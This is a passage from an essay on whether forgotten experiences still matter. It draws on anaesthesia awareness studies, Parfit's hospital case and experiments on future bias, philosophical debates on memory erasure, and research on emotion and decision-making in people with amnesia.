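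Researchers can check whether patients are conscious during an operation by asking them to squeeze a hand. In the isolated forearm technique, which *General Anesthesia* describes, the anaesthetist inflates a tight cuff around the upper arm before giving the paralysing drug. The cuff keeps the drug out of the forearm, so the patient can still move that hand. Researchers take a squeeze as a sign of *connected consciousness*, which the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022) describes as being able to respond to outside stimuli under anaesthetic, often without recalling them later.

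*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), by Robert Sanders and colleagues, reports a study of 260 adults at six sites. The researchers gave the command shortly after a breathing tube was placed in each patient's windpipe. Twelve patients (4.6 per cent) responded, and five of them squeezed again to signal that they were in pain. None of the 253 patients questioned after surgery remembered anything from the operation.

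Because of the age difference, Richard Lennertz, Sanders and colleagues ran a second study with patients aged 18 to 40. According to Scimex's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be ‘conscious’ following intubation*, it involved 338 people at ten hospitals. Thirty-seven of them (11 per cent) responded to commands, and about half of those indicated they were in pain, Medical Brief reports. Nobody remembered the commands, though one person clearly recalled the surgery. Patients who received anaesthetic continuously before the tube went in were less likely to respond.

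Other forearm studies have found much higher rates. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which 393 of 1,131 patients (34.8 per cent) responded at some point. But Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, points out that the technique lets anaesthetists use very low doses and increase them when a patient responds. The pooled rate is therefore a poor guide to ordinary surgery. Sanders and colleagues studied routine practice and consider their lower figure conservative.

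Researchers disagree about how much we can infer about pain from a squeeze. Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues (2018) call the technique the current gold standard for detecting connected consciousness. A patient who squeezes on request has presumably heard and understood the request. The second squeeze is harder to dismiss as an automatic response to a voice, because seven of the twelve patients in the 2017 study did not give one. However, some of those seven may have lost consciousness again between the two questions.

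Pandit, more cautiously, does not treat the movements as proof of consciousness. Patients in these studies usually move the free hand only when told to, whereas we might expect someone in agony to move it to get attention. They also remember little or nothing and show no later trauma, unlike some patients who wake up fully paralysed, who often find being unable to move worse than the pain.

A squeeze also doesn't show how bad the pain is or how long it lasts. In the 2017 study, the command came just after the tube went in, so the patients may have been reporting discomfort from the tube, and the study didn't examine most of the operation. A patient who doesn't squeeze may still be having experiences, since people can be conscious without being aware of their surroundings or able to respond.

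Even with those reservations, forgotten pain during surgery may be much more common than remembered pain. Pandit cites a large British audit that found about one case of accidental awareness in every 8,000 anaesthetics with a paralysing drug. In the 2017 study, five patients in 260 signalled pain, a rate about 150 times higher. If only one in ten of those signals reflected real pain, forgotten pain would still be about 15 times as common as the awareness found in the audit. On the "worth nothing" view, hospitals' only reasons to give those patients more anaesthetic would be to protect their bodies and prevent memories.

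### Ten hours yesterday or one hour tomorrow

Derek Parfit used a hospital case to ask how we feel about forgotten pain once it is over. *Discounting past experience and the utility of memory* (Shardlow, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes the version in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. You are in hospital for an excruciating operation that surgeons must do while you are awake and without anaesthetic. Afterwards, patients receive a drug that makes them forget the last few hours. You wake up with no memory of falling asleep and ask a nurse whether you have had the operation. The nurse isn't sure whether you had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow.

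Parfit thought you would rather learn that you had a ten-hour operation yesterday than that you still faced a one-hour one, even though your life would then contain nine more hours of agony. Caring more about future pains and pleasures than about equal past ones is called *future bias*. In its absolute form, a pain doesn't count at all once it is over. Parfit questioned whether the preference is rational, according to Inside Story's retelling of the case.

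He added the amnesia drug so that unpleasant memories would not affect the answer. But yesterday's pain is then both past and forgotten, and either fact could explain why people would be relieved. This case alone therefore doesn't show whether forgetting a pain makes it matter less.

Later experiments tested people's preferences about past and future pain with and without amnesia. Shardlow and colleagues summarise a 2020 study by Ruth Lee and colleagues that used a story in which nobody had amnesia. Adults preferred pain to be in the past when the amounts were equal, but most gave up that preference as soon as the past held more pain than the future. In 2022 Lee and colleagues asked adults to imagine waking up disoriented, with either ten painful events behind them or one still to come. If the amnesia was permanent, most hoped for the ten past events. If their memories were about to return,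 they showed no clear preference.

So Parfit's prediction holds up well when the pain will never come back to mind, and poorly when it will. The ten events were past in both versions, and only the prospect of remembering them changed, so the simplest explanation is that people counted the returning memories as something unpleasant still to come. Preston Greene and colleagues found that most people would rather have had ten bad experiences already than face one more, but their study used stories about an astronaut's meals, and remembering a disliked meal is presumably less of a burden than remembering an operation.

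### One hour remembered or ten hours forgotten

In all these studies, people chose between a past option and a future one. Shardlow and colleagues instead used two options that were both in the past or both in the future, so that only the amount of pain and the memory of it differed. In their first experiment, 325 adults read about an invented brain disease with two forms. One form needs an hour of intensely painful radiation treatment, which the patient forgets at first but remembers after a night's sleep. The other needs ten hours of the same treatment, which the patient never remembers. Both treatments always work and carry the same health risks.

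Some participants imagined that the treatment was still to come, and others that it was over. The researchers asked half of each group what news they hoped to hear from the nurse, and the other half which patient they would rather be. The table gives the share who preferred ten forgotten hours to one remembered hour. Each cell represents about 80 people.

| | Hoping for news | Choosing which patient to be |
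|---|---|---|
| Treatment still to come | 14% | 10% |
| Treatment already over | 41% | 27% |

Hardly anyone thought forgetting was worth nine more hours of pain when the treatment was still to come, but about a third did when it was over. The difference between past and future was statistically significant, but the difference between the two ways of asking was not. Some people considering a future treatment may have been thinking of the dread beforehand, which would be worse before a ten-hour treatment.

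Participants in this experiment had to pick one treatment, even if they had no preference. A second experiment, with 89 adults, repeated the version in which the treatment is over and people await news, but let participants say they had no preference. Forty-two (47 per cent) hoped for one remembered hour, 29 (33 per cent) for ten forgotten hours, and 18 (20 per cent) had no preference. The gap between the first two groups was too small to rule out chance.

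The researchers then asked how long each person's preferred treatment would have to be before they switched to the other one. People who had hoped for ten forgotten hours could choose any length from 20 to 100 hours, or say they would never switch. About 60 per cent switched by 25 hours, and about a quarter said they never would. Of those who had hoped for one remembered hour, about 12 per cent switched when it became two hours. About a quarter switched only at ten hours, the same length as the forgotten treatment, and another quarter said they would never switch.

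These answers allow a rough calculation. Let *f* be how bad a person thinks each hour of past, forgotten pain is, and *m* how bad it is to live with the memory of the one remembered hour. Someone who prefers ten forgotten hours to one remembered hour thinks that

**10f < f + m, so m > 9f**

If the same person switches when the forgotten treatment reaches 25 hours, then

**25f > f + m, so m < 24f**

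For this person, an hour of remembered pain is as bad as 9 to 24 hours of forgotten pain. This assumes that every hour is equally bad, which may not be true. But if forgotten pain had no weight (*f* = 0), making the forgotten treatment longer would never change anyone's mind. Only the people who refused to switch at any length, about 8 per cent of the sample, behaved as if forgotten pain didn't matter.

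Their reasons were less consistent. Of the 29 people who preferred ten forgotten hours, 17 chose an explanation in which past pain they would never remember was not unpleasant for them at all, however long it lasted. Seven of the 17 said this was because it was over and done with, and ten because in some sense it had not happened to them. Yet only about seven of the 29 said no length would make them switch. So at least ten people who said the length didn't matter also named a length at which it did.

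The people who preferred one remembered hour also had mixed reasons. Of the 42, fifteen said ten hours would be hard to bear, nine said fewer hours of pain were less unpleasant, and six did not want to forget parts of their lives, even bad ones. When the researchers asked the fifteen to explain further, five said they worried about lasting effects on mind or body, although the story had ruled out any difference in long-term health risks. Such worries may have made forgotten pain look worse to some people. The severity of participants' own worst pain made no detectable difference to their choices.

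### Relief and value

These studies measure what people hope for, which may not be what is good for them. In the first experiment, both groups considered the same two treatments, involving the same pain, but support for the forgotten treatment rose from about one in eight beforehand to one in three afterwards. If a life with ten hours of agony is worse than a life with one hour, it is worse both before and after the operation, even if the patient feels differently about it afterwards.

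A defender of future bias could reply that we can assess either how good a life is as a whole or how good the rest of it will be. Shardlow and colleagues draw a similar contrast between a whole-life perspective and a future-facing one. When we assess only the rest of a life, it makes perfect sense to hope that the pain is over. But a defender who gives this reply concedes that the forgotten hours still count when we assess the whole life, and the comparative account of harm uses lifetime well-being.

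Another, simpler explanation for the relief is that people can prepare for or avoid future pain but can do nothing about past pain. In a study by Andrew Latham and colleagues, which Shardlow and colleagues describe, fewer participants showed future bias when they imagined that they could change the past. People may therefore care less about past pain partly because worrying about it is no use. Someone can sensibly stop worrying about an operation once it is over without believing that it was harmless.

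Someone who holds a desire theory of well-being might answer that what matters is what people want, so yesterday's pain was not bad for the patient if they don't mind it today. But in Kahneman's case the patient begged the surgeon to stop, and forgetting the pain later doesn't make that desire any weaker when they had it. A desire theorist would need a special reason to let the patient's later indifference override it. Ten of the participants said that a forgotten pain in some sense happened to someone else, but it would still have been bad for that person.

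Shardlow and colleagues tested only pain, and they suggest that people might respond quite differently to pleasant experiences. The claim that the party keeps its value therefore rests mainly on the argument that later forgetting cannot make an enjoyable evening any less enjoyable while it lasted. The guest can still be disappointed the next morning when they try to remember the party and can't, but that disappointment doesn't reduce the 10 units from the night before.

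## What does having the memory add to a person's life?

If the party is still worth 10 units after the guest forgets it, the guest can lose only the 3 units assigned to remembering in the earlier sums. Several goods could make up those 3 units. A memory can give pleasure, teach something, keep a friendship going, or give a person a truer picture of their own past. Some philosophers would add that it helps a life form a coherent story. A forgetful guest might recover part of this by reading a diary or asking a friend, so how much of each good is lost depends on how well a second-hand account can replace the memory.

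### Looking back with pleasure

All three families of theories about well-being can count the pleasure of remembering as a benefit. Hedonists count it because it is a pleasure, desire theorists count it if the person wants it, and most objective lists include enjoyment. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, observes that people want to remember a good time with satisfaction as well as know that they had it.

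A diary can more easily give someone knowledge of a forgotten experience than the satisfaction of remembering it. A guest who reads "danced until two, terrible speech from Ana" learns that the evening went well, and may smile, but it is rather like reading about someone else's party. A film would do better, because the guest could at least laugh at the speech again.

The loss of pleasure may still be small, because people with many good memories can recall a different one. Suppose the guest would have spent a train journey thinking about the party, and thinks about last summer's holiday instead. If remembering the party would have given 3 units of pleasure and remembering the holiday gives 2.5, the guest loses half a unit. Someone with few happy memories has no such replacement and would lose nearly all 3.

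### Facts and lessons

Hedonists value knowledge of the past only for its results, while objective-list theorists can also count it as good in itself. Desire theorists value it if the person wants to know. Whichever view is right, a diary can supply much of this knowledge, sometimes better than memory can. *Memory Erasure and the Objection from Truthfulness* (Erler 2022) describes a study by Ulric Neisser and Nicole Harsch of how people remembered hearing about the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Two and a half years later, their accounts scored an average of 2.95 out of 7 for accuracy when compared with what they had reported shortly after the event. Another study, of memories of 11 September 2001, found about 70 per cent accuracy after three years. Erler notes that people generally remember the gist better than the details. A guest who wants to know years later who gave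 the speech should probably trust a diary entry written that night over their own memory.

But a diary contains only what its writer thought worth recording. The President's Council on Bioethics pointed out that people often see the significance of an event only much later. A guest who remembers the party can search the memory for a name that meant nothing at the time. A guest who has only a diary that leaves the name out has to hope that somebody else noticed it.

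A person can remember a mistake accurately and still draw a false conclusion from it. Erler borrows an example from the philosopher Walter Glannon, in which a young scientist makes a serious factual error in a conference talk and cannot answer the experts who point it out. The memory is useful if it leads the scientist to prepare more for the next talk, but the scientist might instead wrongly conclude that they have no talent and take a clerical job.

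A note saying "check the figures next time" would contain the same lesson, though it might have less force than remembering the silence in the room. Similarly, good notes would preserve most of the useful information for the worker who forgets a day's task, except what the worker never thought to write down.

### The other people who were there

Many friendships include reminiscing about evenings spent together. Objective-list theorists can count the friendship as a benefit, hedonists the enjoyment, and desire theorists whatever the friends want from each other. If a guest has forgotten a party, a friend can tell them everything about it, but the guest can't join in remembering it, correct the story or add to it.

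Forgetting can also hurt other people. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Basu (2022) writes that it hurts when a student forgets a meeting with her, because it means she is unimportant to the student. It hurt far more when her parents forgot to pick her up from school. She took both as signs of how much somebody cared. A blackout or an operator's deletion doesn't show how much the guest cares, so a friend who learns why the guest can't remember may be worried rather than offended. The friend might still be offended if the guest had asked for the deletion.

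Grau thinks that choosing to delete your memories of someone can harm that person even if they never discover it. In the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2004), Clementine pays a company to remove all her memories of her former partner, Joel. Grau finds this closer to a betrayal than to burning old love letters, which she would have every right to do. He imagines a drug that makes all of someone's memories of a former spouse false and unflattering. Many people would think it immoral to take the drug, and Grau argues that removing every memory of a person distorts the past too. He concludes that people have a duty to remember those they have been close to, though not necessarily fondly. Trakas's *Ethics and Memory* describes a related view, held by Avishai Margalit and Jeffrey Blustein, that remembering can matter in close relationships as an expression of care, whatever its results.

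Forgetting a party barely affects this duty. The guest still has years of memories of old friends. The guest has forgotten the stranger they met that evening, but four hours together does not create the closeness Grau means, and the stranger can introduce themselves again.

### Grau's experience machine in reverse

Grau's main argument concerns the person who loses the memory. It starts from the classical utilitarian view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. If safely removing a painful memory makes people happier, a utilitarian has to approve of it. Grau thinks this leaves out a loss, which he explains with a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

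Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in for life, and that their refusal would show they care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. In his view, they also want to do things rather than just seem to, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with reality.

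Grau calls memory removal a kind of reverse experience machine. Nozick's machine gives people experiences of their choice, while memory removal takes away their memories of experiences they have had. In both cases, people give up truth for pleasure or relief. Somebody could therefore reasonably refuse the procedure because they don't want to live a lie, even if they would be happier afterwards. Grau admits that he may have no further way to justify valuing truth for its own sake, but replies that a hedonist can't justify valuing pleasure for its own sake either.

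Grau counts the loss of this truth as a deprivation, even for clients who never notice it. He compares them to people who have forgotten that they chose to wear blinkers. A hedonist will reject this claim. An objective-list theorist can accept it, and so can a desire theorist if the client wanted to know the truth.

The comparison with Nozick's machine is weaker for a forgotten party, because the guest really went, danced with real people and made a real friend. The guest had the contact with reality that Nozick thought people in the machine would lack, and later lost only the knowledge of it.

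A guest who thinks the next morning that they stayed at home is wrong about their own life, while one who knows they went but remembers nothing lacks only the details. A two-line note could correct the first guest's mistake, so the loss of truth seems slight.

Ordinary forgetting is another problem for Grau. People forget most of what they did in the evenings within a few years, and few of them think they are living a lie. Grau could answer that the clinic's clients choose to forget. But someone who chooses to forget loses no more of the truth than someone who forgets just as much without choosing to, so the choice would have to matter for some other reason.

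Grau finds another reason in the work of Immanuel Kant, who held that persons, unlike things, have a dignity beyond any price because they can reason and act freely. Kant therefore thought it wrong to use anyone, including oneself, merely as a means. He condemned suicide as an escape from a difficult situation on these grounds, and he also objected to damaging one's own body. Grau argues that memory removal is more clearly objectionable than bodily damage because it damages the mind. He says the clients treat themselves as objects to adjust. They also use their freedom to limit it, because people who know less have fewer options.

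The charge fits Clementine and Joel fairly well, since Grau sees both as unhappy people who tend to harm themselves. It fits the party guest poorly, because a guest who agrees to lose the memory as a condition of getting into the party isn't trying to escape anything and can reason just as well afterwards as before. Grau mentions critics who mocked Kant by asking whether he would also forbid ear piercing and haircuts, and accepts that some exceptions may be necessary.

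Kant also objected to drunkenness, because a drunk person cannot use their freedom. By that standard, the drinking at the party might be worse than the erasure, since losing the memory of one evening hardly restricts anyone's choices unless something happened that they need to know about.

### Does a life have to make sense as a story?

The sums so far have simply added the value of remembering an evening to the value of the evening itself. In *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher David Velleman denies that we can work out the value of a whole life by addition. If *w* stands for how well someone is doing at a given moment, he rejects the formula

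**Value of a life = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ**

Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, then improves to a successful middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, and ends in misery. Suppose each moment in one life is matched by an equally good moment in the other, so that both lives contain the same total well-being. Velleman thinks most people would still judge the improving life to be better for the person who lives it.

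Velleman doubts the possible objection that people secretly imagine the joys and miseries of later life as more intense. He also denies that goods count for more simply because they come later. If a politician could have ten years of success in either his thirties or his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, he might not care which. He would care whether the success came at the end of a slow rise or just before a collapse.

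Velleman's explanation is that later events change the meaning of earlier ones. After ten bad years of marriage, someone who becomes happy with the same partner may see those years as the foundation of the happiness, while someone who divorces and becomes equally happy with a new partner may see them as wasted. Both people are equally well off at every moment, but Velleman thinks the first person's life may be better.

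If he is right, forgetting might damage a life by breaking up its story. But many of the connections he describes are between events, and they exist whether or not anyone remembers them. If the guest met a future husband at the party, that meeting led to the marriage even if the guest has forgotten it. A friend who introduced them can still tell the story.

Memory matters more in another of Velleman's examples. He argues that learning from a misfortune redeems it, whereas learning just as much from an encyclopedia afterward only makes up for it. It would be hard to learn from a misfortune after completely forgetting it, although a diary might help. Erasing the memory of a bad evening could therefore take away the guest's chance to redeem it. A pleasant evening that led to nothing doesn't need redeeming, and the rest of the guest's life story stays much the same without the memory. Adding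 10 and 3 is a reasonable approximation for an evening like that, even if Velleman is right about whole lives.

*A new well-being atomism* (2022) instead argues that the value of a life depends solely on the value of each moment in it. Another chapter titled *Well-Being and Time* makes the related argument that narrative should count only when it affects people's experience. On that view, a gap in the guest's story harms the guest only if it makes some later moment worse.

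The philosopher Galen Strawson makes a different objection, which is that many people, including himself, live perfectly well without experiencing their lives as stories. These people, whom he calls *Episodic*, know that they have a past and may remember plenty of it, but they have little sense that the self they are now was present in it. *Lifetime Well-Being*, a master's thesis defending narrative thinking, includes Strawson among the critics who deny that thinking of one's life as a story has any value.

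Strawson's point is a good reply to the claim that people need a life story to live well. It is less effective against Velleman, because a life could be better because it improves over time, even if the person never thought of it as a story. Schechtman (2022) notes that Velleman also rejects the idea that living well means putting either the present moment or the whole life first. An Episodic guest could still enjoy remembering the party, or need to know what happened there.

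### When the memory is a burden

Some memories make life worse, and the debate about erasing them shows which parts of a memory people most want to keep. The President's Council on Bioethics discussed experiments with propranolol, a drug that blocks the action of stress hormones. Larry Cahill and colleagues gave people either propranolol or a placebo, then an hour later showed them slides accompanied by either a dull story or a tragic one. People who had taken propranolol still found the tragic story extremely sad as they heard it, but the drug weakened their memory of it. Two weeks later, the placebo group remembered the tragic story in greater detail than the dull one, and the propranolol group did not.

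The Council worried that somebody who took such a drug after witnessing a murder might come to think that the murder "wasn't so terrible". It also considered Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth, who is tormented by her part in a murder. If a drug cured her of guilt, she would still be a murderer but would no longer have a troubled conscience. In the hours after a painful event, nobody can know whether a person will eventually find a way to live with it.

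Grau shares the concern about truth but not the Council's fear of changing people's identities, since many harmless activities change who people are. He also accepts that removing a memory can be the lesser of two evils, and that it would be cruel to deny relief to someone with severe trauma. Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, are more permissive. They think people may decide for themselves unless they would harm others, harm themselves in certain ways, or have a duty to keep that memory. These exceptions would rarely apply to the memory of a party but could easily apply to the memory of a murder.

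In *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, Erler (2010) asks whether people who change their memories are still being true to themselves. In one example, Elisabeth's classmates bullied her at school and never apologised. She still resents them, but after taking a drug that dulls the emotional force of her memories, she finds that she can forgive them. Her friend Sonya was also bullied but was never much troubled by it. In another example, Carl, a criminal who suffered years of abuse, agrees to let doctors erase his memories of the abuse and of his worst crimes in exchange for parole.

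Erler compares three accounts of authenticity. On the first, people choose authentically if they wholeheartedly identify with the desires they act on. The existentialist account also requires them to be honest, including with themselves. On Erler's own account, people should stay faithful to their central traits and commitments when doing so is valuable. He assumes that everyone in the table below wholeheartedly supports their own choice.

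| Choice | Wholeheartedness | Existentialist account | Erler's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lady Macbeth erases the murder | Authentic | Inauthentic | Inauthentic |
| Lady Macbeth only dulls her guilt | Authentic | Unclear | Inauthentic |
| Elisabeth dulls her resentment | Authentic | Authentic | Inauthentic |
| Carl erases his abuse and crimes | Authentic | Inauthentic | Inauthentic |

Elisabeth's case is the hardest to accept. Erler thinks that her resentment and Sonya's easy-going attitude are both reasonable, and that Elisabeth gives up something valuable by making herself react more like Sonya. But Elisabeth's wish to stop resenting people is hers too. Erler allows that the gain in her well-being might outweigh the loss of authenticity, and in a later commentary recommends accepting several conceptions of authenticity, because nobody has decisively shown that one is best. Elisabeth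 also still knows everything that happened at school, so she has lost only a feeling about it.

The guest who happily erases the memory of an ordinary party does well on all three accounts. The choice is wholehearted, it is honest if the guest keeps a note saying that they went, and the memory of one party is unlikely to support any trait that makes the guest who they are.

In his later work on truthfulness, Erler says it is sometimes permissible to erase an ordinary painful memory even when keeping it would be better. The scientist who gave the bad talk could keep the memory and use it as motivation to do important work, or erase it and have a calmer, less distinguished career. Erler thinks erasing it once would not be wrong, but he would judge the scientist more harshly for erasing the memory of every setback.

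Erler also suggests a compromise in which people lose the vivid memory of an event but keep the knowledge that it happened. He thinks most erasures would end up like this anyway, because people who knew they had erased something would get curious and find out what it was. The compromise works well for bullying or a disastrous talk, since the person may escape much of the pain of reliving the event and still keep the information they need. It works much less well for a good party, because most of the fun of remembering it comes from reliving the evening.

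### The good of being forgotten

Basu argues that forgetting can be a duty to other people, because they find it harder to change if everyone around them remembers who they used to be. She gives the example of coming out to her parents, who had constructed stories about who she would become and would have wronged her by holding on to those stories afterwards. She makes a similar case for expunging the arrest records of young offenders, so that an old mistake doesn't restrict the rest of someone's life.

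She distinguishes no-trace forgetting, in which nothing is left, from two milder kinds. In archival forgetting, a memory fades into the background but the person can still recall it. In siloing, the person keeps a memory apart from the rest of their thinking, perhaps because someone has asked them to.

Suppose the guest made a fool of themselves at the party. Basu's argument gives the other guests a reason to forget it, or at least to stop bringing it up. The argument gives the guest much less reason to erase their own memory, because forty witnesses would still remember, and the guest would no longer know what to apologise for.

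Archival forgetting would suit the guest better, because the evening would stop coming to mind at three in the morning but the guest could still recall it if a friend mentioned it. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a man, Funes, who could not forget anything, and both Basu and the President's Council on Bioethics treat his perfect memory as a misfortune. Glannon, in *The Neuroethics of Memory*, adds that people need to forget some things to learn new ones. None of this is a reason to erase a good memory that causes no trouble.

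### Which memories matter most

The figure of 3 units was a guess about an ordinary party. It would be much higher for an event that mattered to the person, such as a wedding, partly because people recall such events for decades and partly because so much else in their lives relates to them.

It also matters whether anything could take the memory's place. Basu writes that she wishes she could remember the voice of her grandmother, who died half a lifetime ago. Relatives could tell her more about her grandmother's life, but without a recording, nobody could restore the voice. The memory of one weekly pub quiz, by contrast, is much like the memory of the next. But even at an ordinary party, a guest may have had a conversation in the kitchen that nobody else heard, and a friend's account of the party will not include it.

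A memory matters more when other people depend on it. Zawadzki (2023) argues that judging a change to someone's memory requires considering their social context. If the guest promised to help someone move house, forgetting the promise could harm the other person more than it harms the guest. A reminder would solve that problem, but it would not work for a secret that only the guest was trusted to remember.

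The value of the worker's memory of the task depends mostly on what happens next. If the job is finished for good, the memory may be worth very little. If the worker has to repeat the job or explain a decision made that afternoon, the memory could be worth more than any pleasure from that day.

People often learn how much a memory matters only after they have had time to use it. A stranger whom a guest meets in the kitchen at a party may later become the guest's husband or may never matter to the guest, and an operator who deletes the memory of the party that night cannot know which.

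## What remains in a person after the memory has gone?

Studies of severe memory loss suggest that forgotten events can still affect people's feelings, skills and preferences. People who call a forgotten party or operation harmless often assume that it has no further effect on the person. But a guest who has forgotten meeting a stranger in the kitchen may still warm to that stranger the next time they meet. If so, more is at stake than the 10 units for the evening and the 3 for looking back on it.

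### Sadness that outlasts the film

Feinstein, Duff and Tranel (2010), in *Sustained experience of emotion after loss of memory in patients with amnesia*, tested whether a feeling can last without the memory of what caused it. They studied five patients with damage to both halves of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that moves new memories into long-term storage, and five people without such damage. Everyone watched about 20 minutes of sad film clips on one day and happy ones on another. The sad clips included a funeral in *Steel Magnolias*, and the happy ones included practical jokes from *America's Funniest Home Videos* (Scientific American, *Happy or sad, emotions persisted beyond remembering an event*). Participants rated their feelings before the clips and three times in the half hour after them, and took a memory test five to ten minutes after the clips ended.

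The patients cried at the sad clips and laughed at the funny ones, but soon remembered little of either. National Geographic's *Amnesiacs show that emotions linger long after memories fade* reports that the comparison group recalled six to eight times as many details. One patient cried for several minutes and then could not recall any details of what had upset her, yet she stayed sad for well over half an hour. The patients' happiness lasted about as long as the comparison group's, and their sadness lasted longer.

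In *Feelings without memory in Alzheimer disease*, Guzmán-Vélez, Feinstein and Tranel (2014) ran a similar experiment with 17 people who probably had Alzheimer's disease and 17 healthy people of the same age, sex and education. Ten of the patients had very mild dementia and seven had mild dementia, according to the Danish dementia centre's *Robust følelsesmæssig erindring ved Alzheimers sygdom*. They watched eight clips for each emotion, about 18 minutes in all. One of the sad clips came from *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother at a concentration camp has to choose which of her children to keep.

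Sadness and happiness both outlasted the patients' memory of the films, sadness more clearly. Neuroskeptic reports in *The Memory Fades, The Emotion Remains* that four patients could not recall any facts about the sad films, yet all four were still sad after the memory test, and three were still sad half an hour after the films.

Both studies were small, but they found the same pattern in two different conditions. Neither followed people's feelings for much more than half an hour, so they don't show that a guest's good mood would last until the next morning. The memories in both studies also never became lasting ones. If an operator deleted a stored memory from an em and left its mood alone, the result might be similar, but nobody can test that yet.

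### When people don't know why they are sad

One patient in the 2010 study said that she accepted good feelings without wondering where they came from, but "when I'm feeling really sad, then I have to find out why". Guzmán-Vélez and colleagues suggest that an unexplained bad feeling sets off a search for its cause. Someone who has forgotten the cause can't find it, so they keep attending to the feeling and it takes longer to fade.

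The evidence for this explanation is thin. Across all 34 people in the Alzheimer's study, those who remembered less about the films tended to be sadder at the final rating. The correlation was −0.37, which means differences in memory account for about 14 per cent of the variation in sadness. But this calculation combines patients with healthy people, and Alzheimer's disease might make sadness last longer for reasons unrelated to forgetting. The psychologist Merel Kindt, who studies fear memories, told National Geographic that Feinstein's team could easily have tested the idea by telling some patients why they were sad. If searching for a reason prolongs the sadness, those patients should have recovered sooner.

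Feinstein and colleagues also warned that erasing bad memories might prolong distress. Suppose the guest quarrels with an old friend at the party, and remembering the quarrel would cause them 3 units of distress. Erasing the memory that night would prevent those 3 units, but if the guest then spent the next day miserable without knowing why, the net reduction might be only 1 or 2. The risk should be much smaller for a memory erased years later, when the original mood has gone. A note that said "you argued with Ana" might stop the guest wondering why they felt miserable, though it would also bring back some of what they had wanted to forget.

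### Skills and dislikes without recollection

Psychologists long took H.M.'s (Henry Molaison's) progress at mirror drawing as proof that people can acquire a skill without consciously knowing how they do it. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*, a 2024 review, weakens the example. When researchers asked people learning a mirror-reversed task where they were trying to aim, the answers suggested that more than 90 per cent of the learning came from deliberate strategy. H.M. may therefore have worked out what to do afresh each day.

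In *New Learning of Music after Bilateral Medial Temporal Lobe Damage*, Valtonen, Gregory and colleagues (2014) accepted that people with hippocampal damage can still learn simple movements, but treated it as an open question whether they could learn to play new music. An eight-hour workday may have more in common with playing music than with a simple task like tracing a star. Someone who forgot a day of folding boxes would probably keep more of what they had learned than someone who forgot a day of sorting out a company's accounts.

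People can also learn to avoid something without remembering why. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* recounts how, in the early twentieth century, the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked an amnesic patient as he shook her hand. Some time later she was reluctant to shake his hand, though she had no specific memory of the pin. This is an anecdote about one patient, but *Like a rolling stone*, a 2022 article on psychotherapy for people with profound amnesia, cites wider evidence that such people learn which experiences are good or bad for them and use this to make decisions. It argues that this ability is crucial to forming and keeping relationships.

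A worker who spent the forgotten day with an abusive client might therefore dread the next appointment without knowing why. The dread could be useful, since it might keep the worker away from the client. But it is also a harm caused by the forgotten day, and the worker would not think to connect the two.

### K.C. and the future

K.C. could not relive any event from his own life or picture his future. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day, he did not know and described his state of mind as "blank". He compared it to swimming in the middle of a lake with nothing to hold him up. Remarks like these have led many writers to describe people with his kind of amnesia as stuck in the present.

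In *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time*, Craver, Kwan and colleagues (2014) disagree. K.C., who had episodic amnesia, told them that future events eventually become past, and that a murderer can never undo the murder. He put 10 of 15 events from his life between 1960 and 1981 in the right order. He knew nothing about four of the five he misplaced, three of which were accidents that had knocked him unconscious. However, he placed events too close together and too near the present, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

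On a questionnaire about attitudes to time, K.C. scored in the lowest percentile for living for the pleasure of the moment and only slightly higher for fatalism. His highest scores were for thinking well of his past and for looking to the future.

People could give such answers without acting on them, so the researchers also asked K.C. to choose between money now and more money later. Most people value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call temporal discounting. A common formula for it is

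**V = A / (1 + kD)**

where *V* is what the reward is worth to the person today, *A* is the amount, *D* is the delay, and *k* is how steeply the person discounts. If *k* is 0.1 per year, $2,000 in ten years is worth 2,000 / (1 + 1), or $1,000, today. Someone trapped in the present should have a very high *k* and take almost any sum now. Someone for whom time meant nothing should have a *k* of zero and always wait for the larger sum.

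For rewards of $100 and $2,000 delayed by up to ten years, K.C.'s choices were statistically indistinguishable from those of people his age. Three other people with amnesia, D.A., D.G. and H.C., also chose much as healthy people did.

K.C. could know that $2,000 is worth having without picturing what he would do with it. *A Critical Role for the Hippocampus in the Valuation of Imagined Outcomes* describes choices in which people could see the immediate reward but had to imagine the later one. Alzheimer's patients were unusually impulsive in these choices specifically. K.C. might likewise have found it hard to refuse a slice of cake now for a better dinner next week.

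Craver and colleagues also tested K.C. with a puzzle named after the economist Maurice Allais. In a standard version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. People then choose between an 11 per cent chance of $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and many of those who took the certain million now choose the chance of $5 million. The two answers are inconsistent, because the second choice is the first with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million removed from both options.

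One explanation is that people expect to regret gambling away a sure million. K.C. showed the effect as strongly as healthy people did, which suggests that he too may have been allowing for future regret. This is weaker evidence than the choices about money over time, since people may just like certainty. K.C. could explain what regret was, but he could not name any regret of his own or anyone else's.

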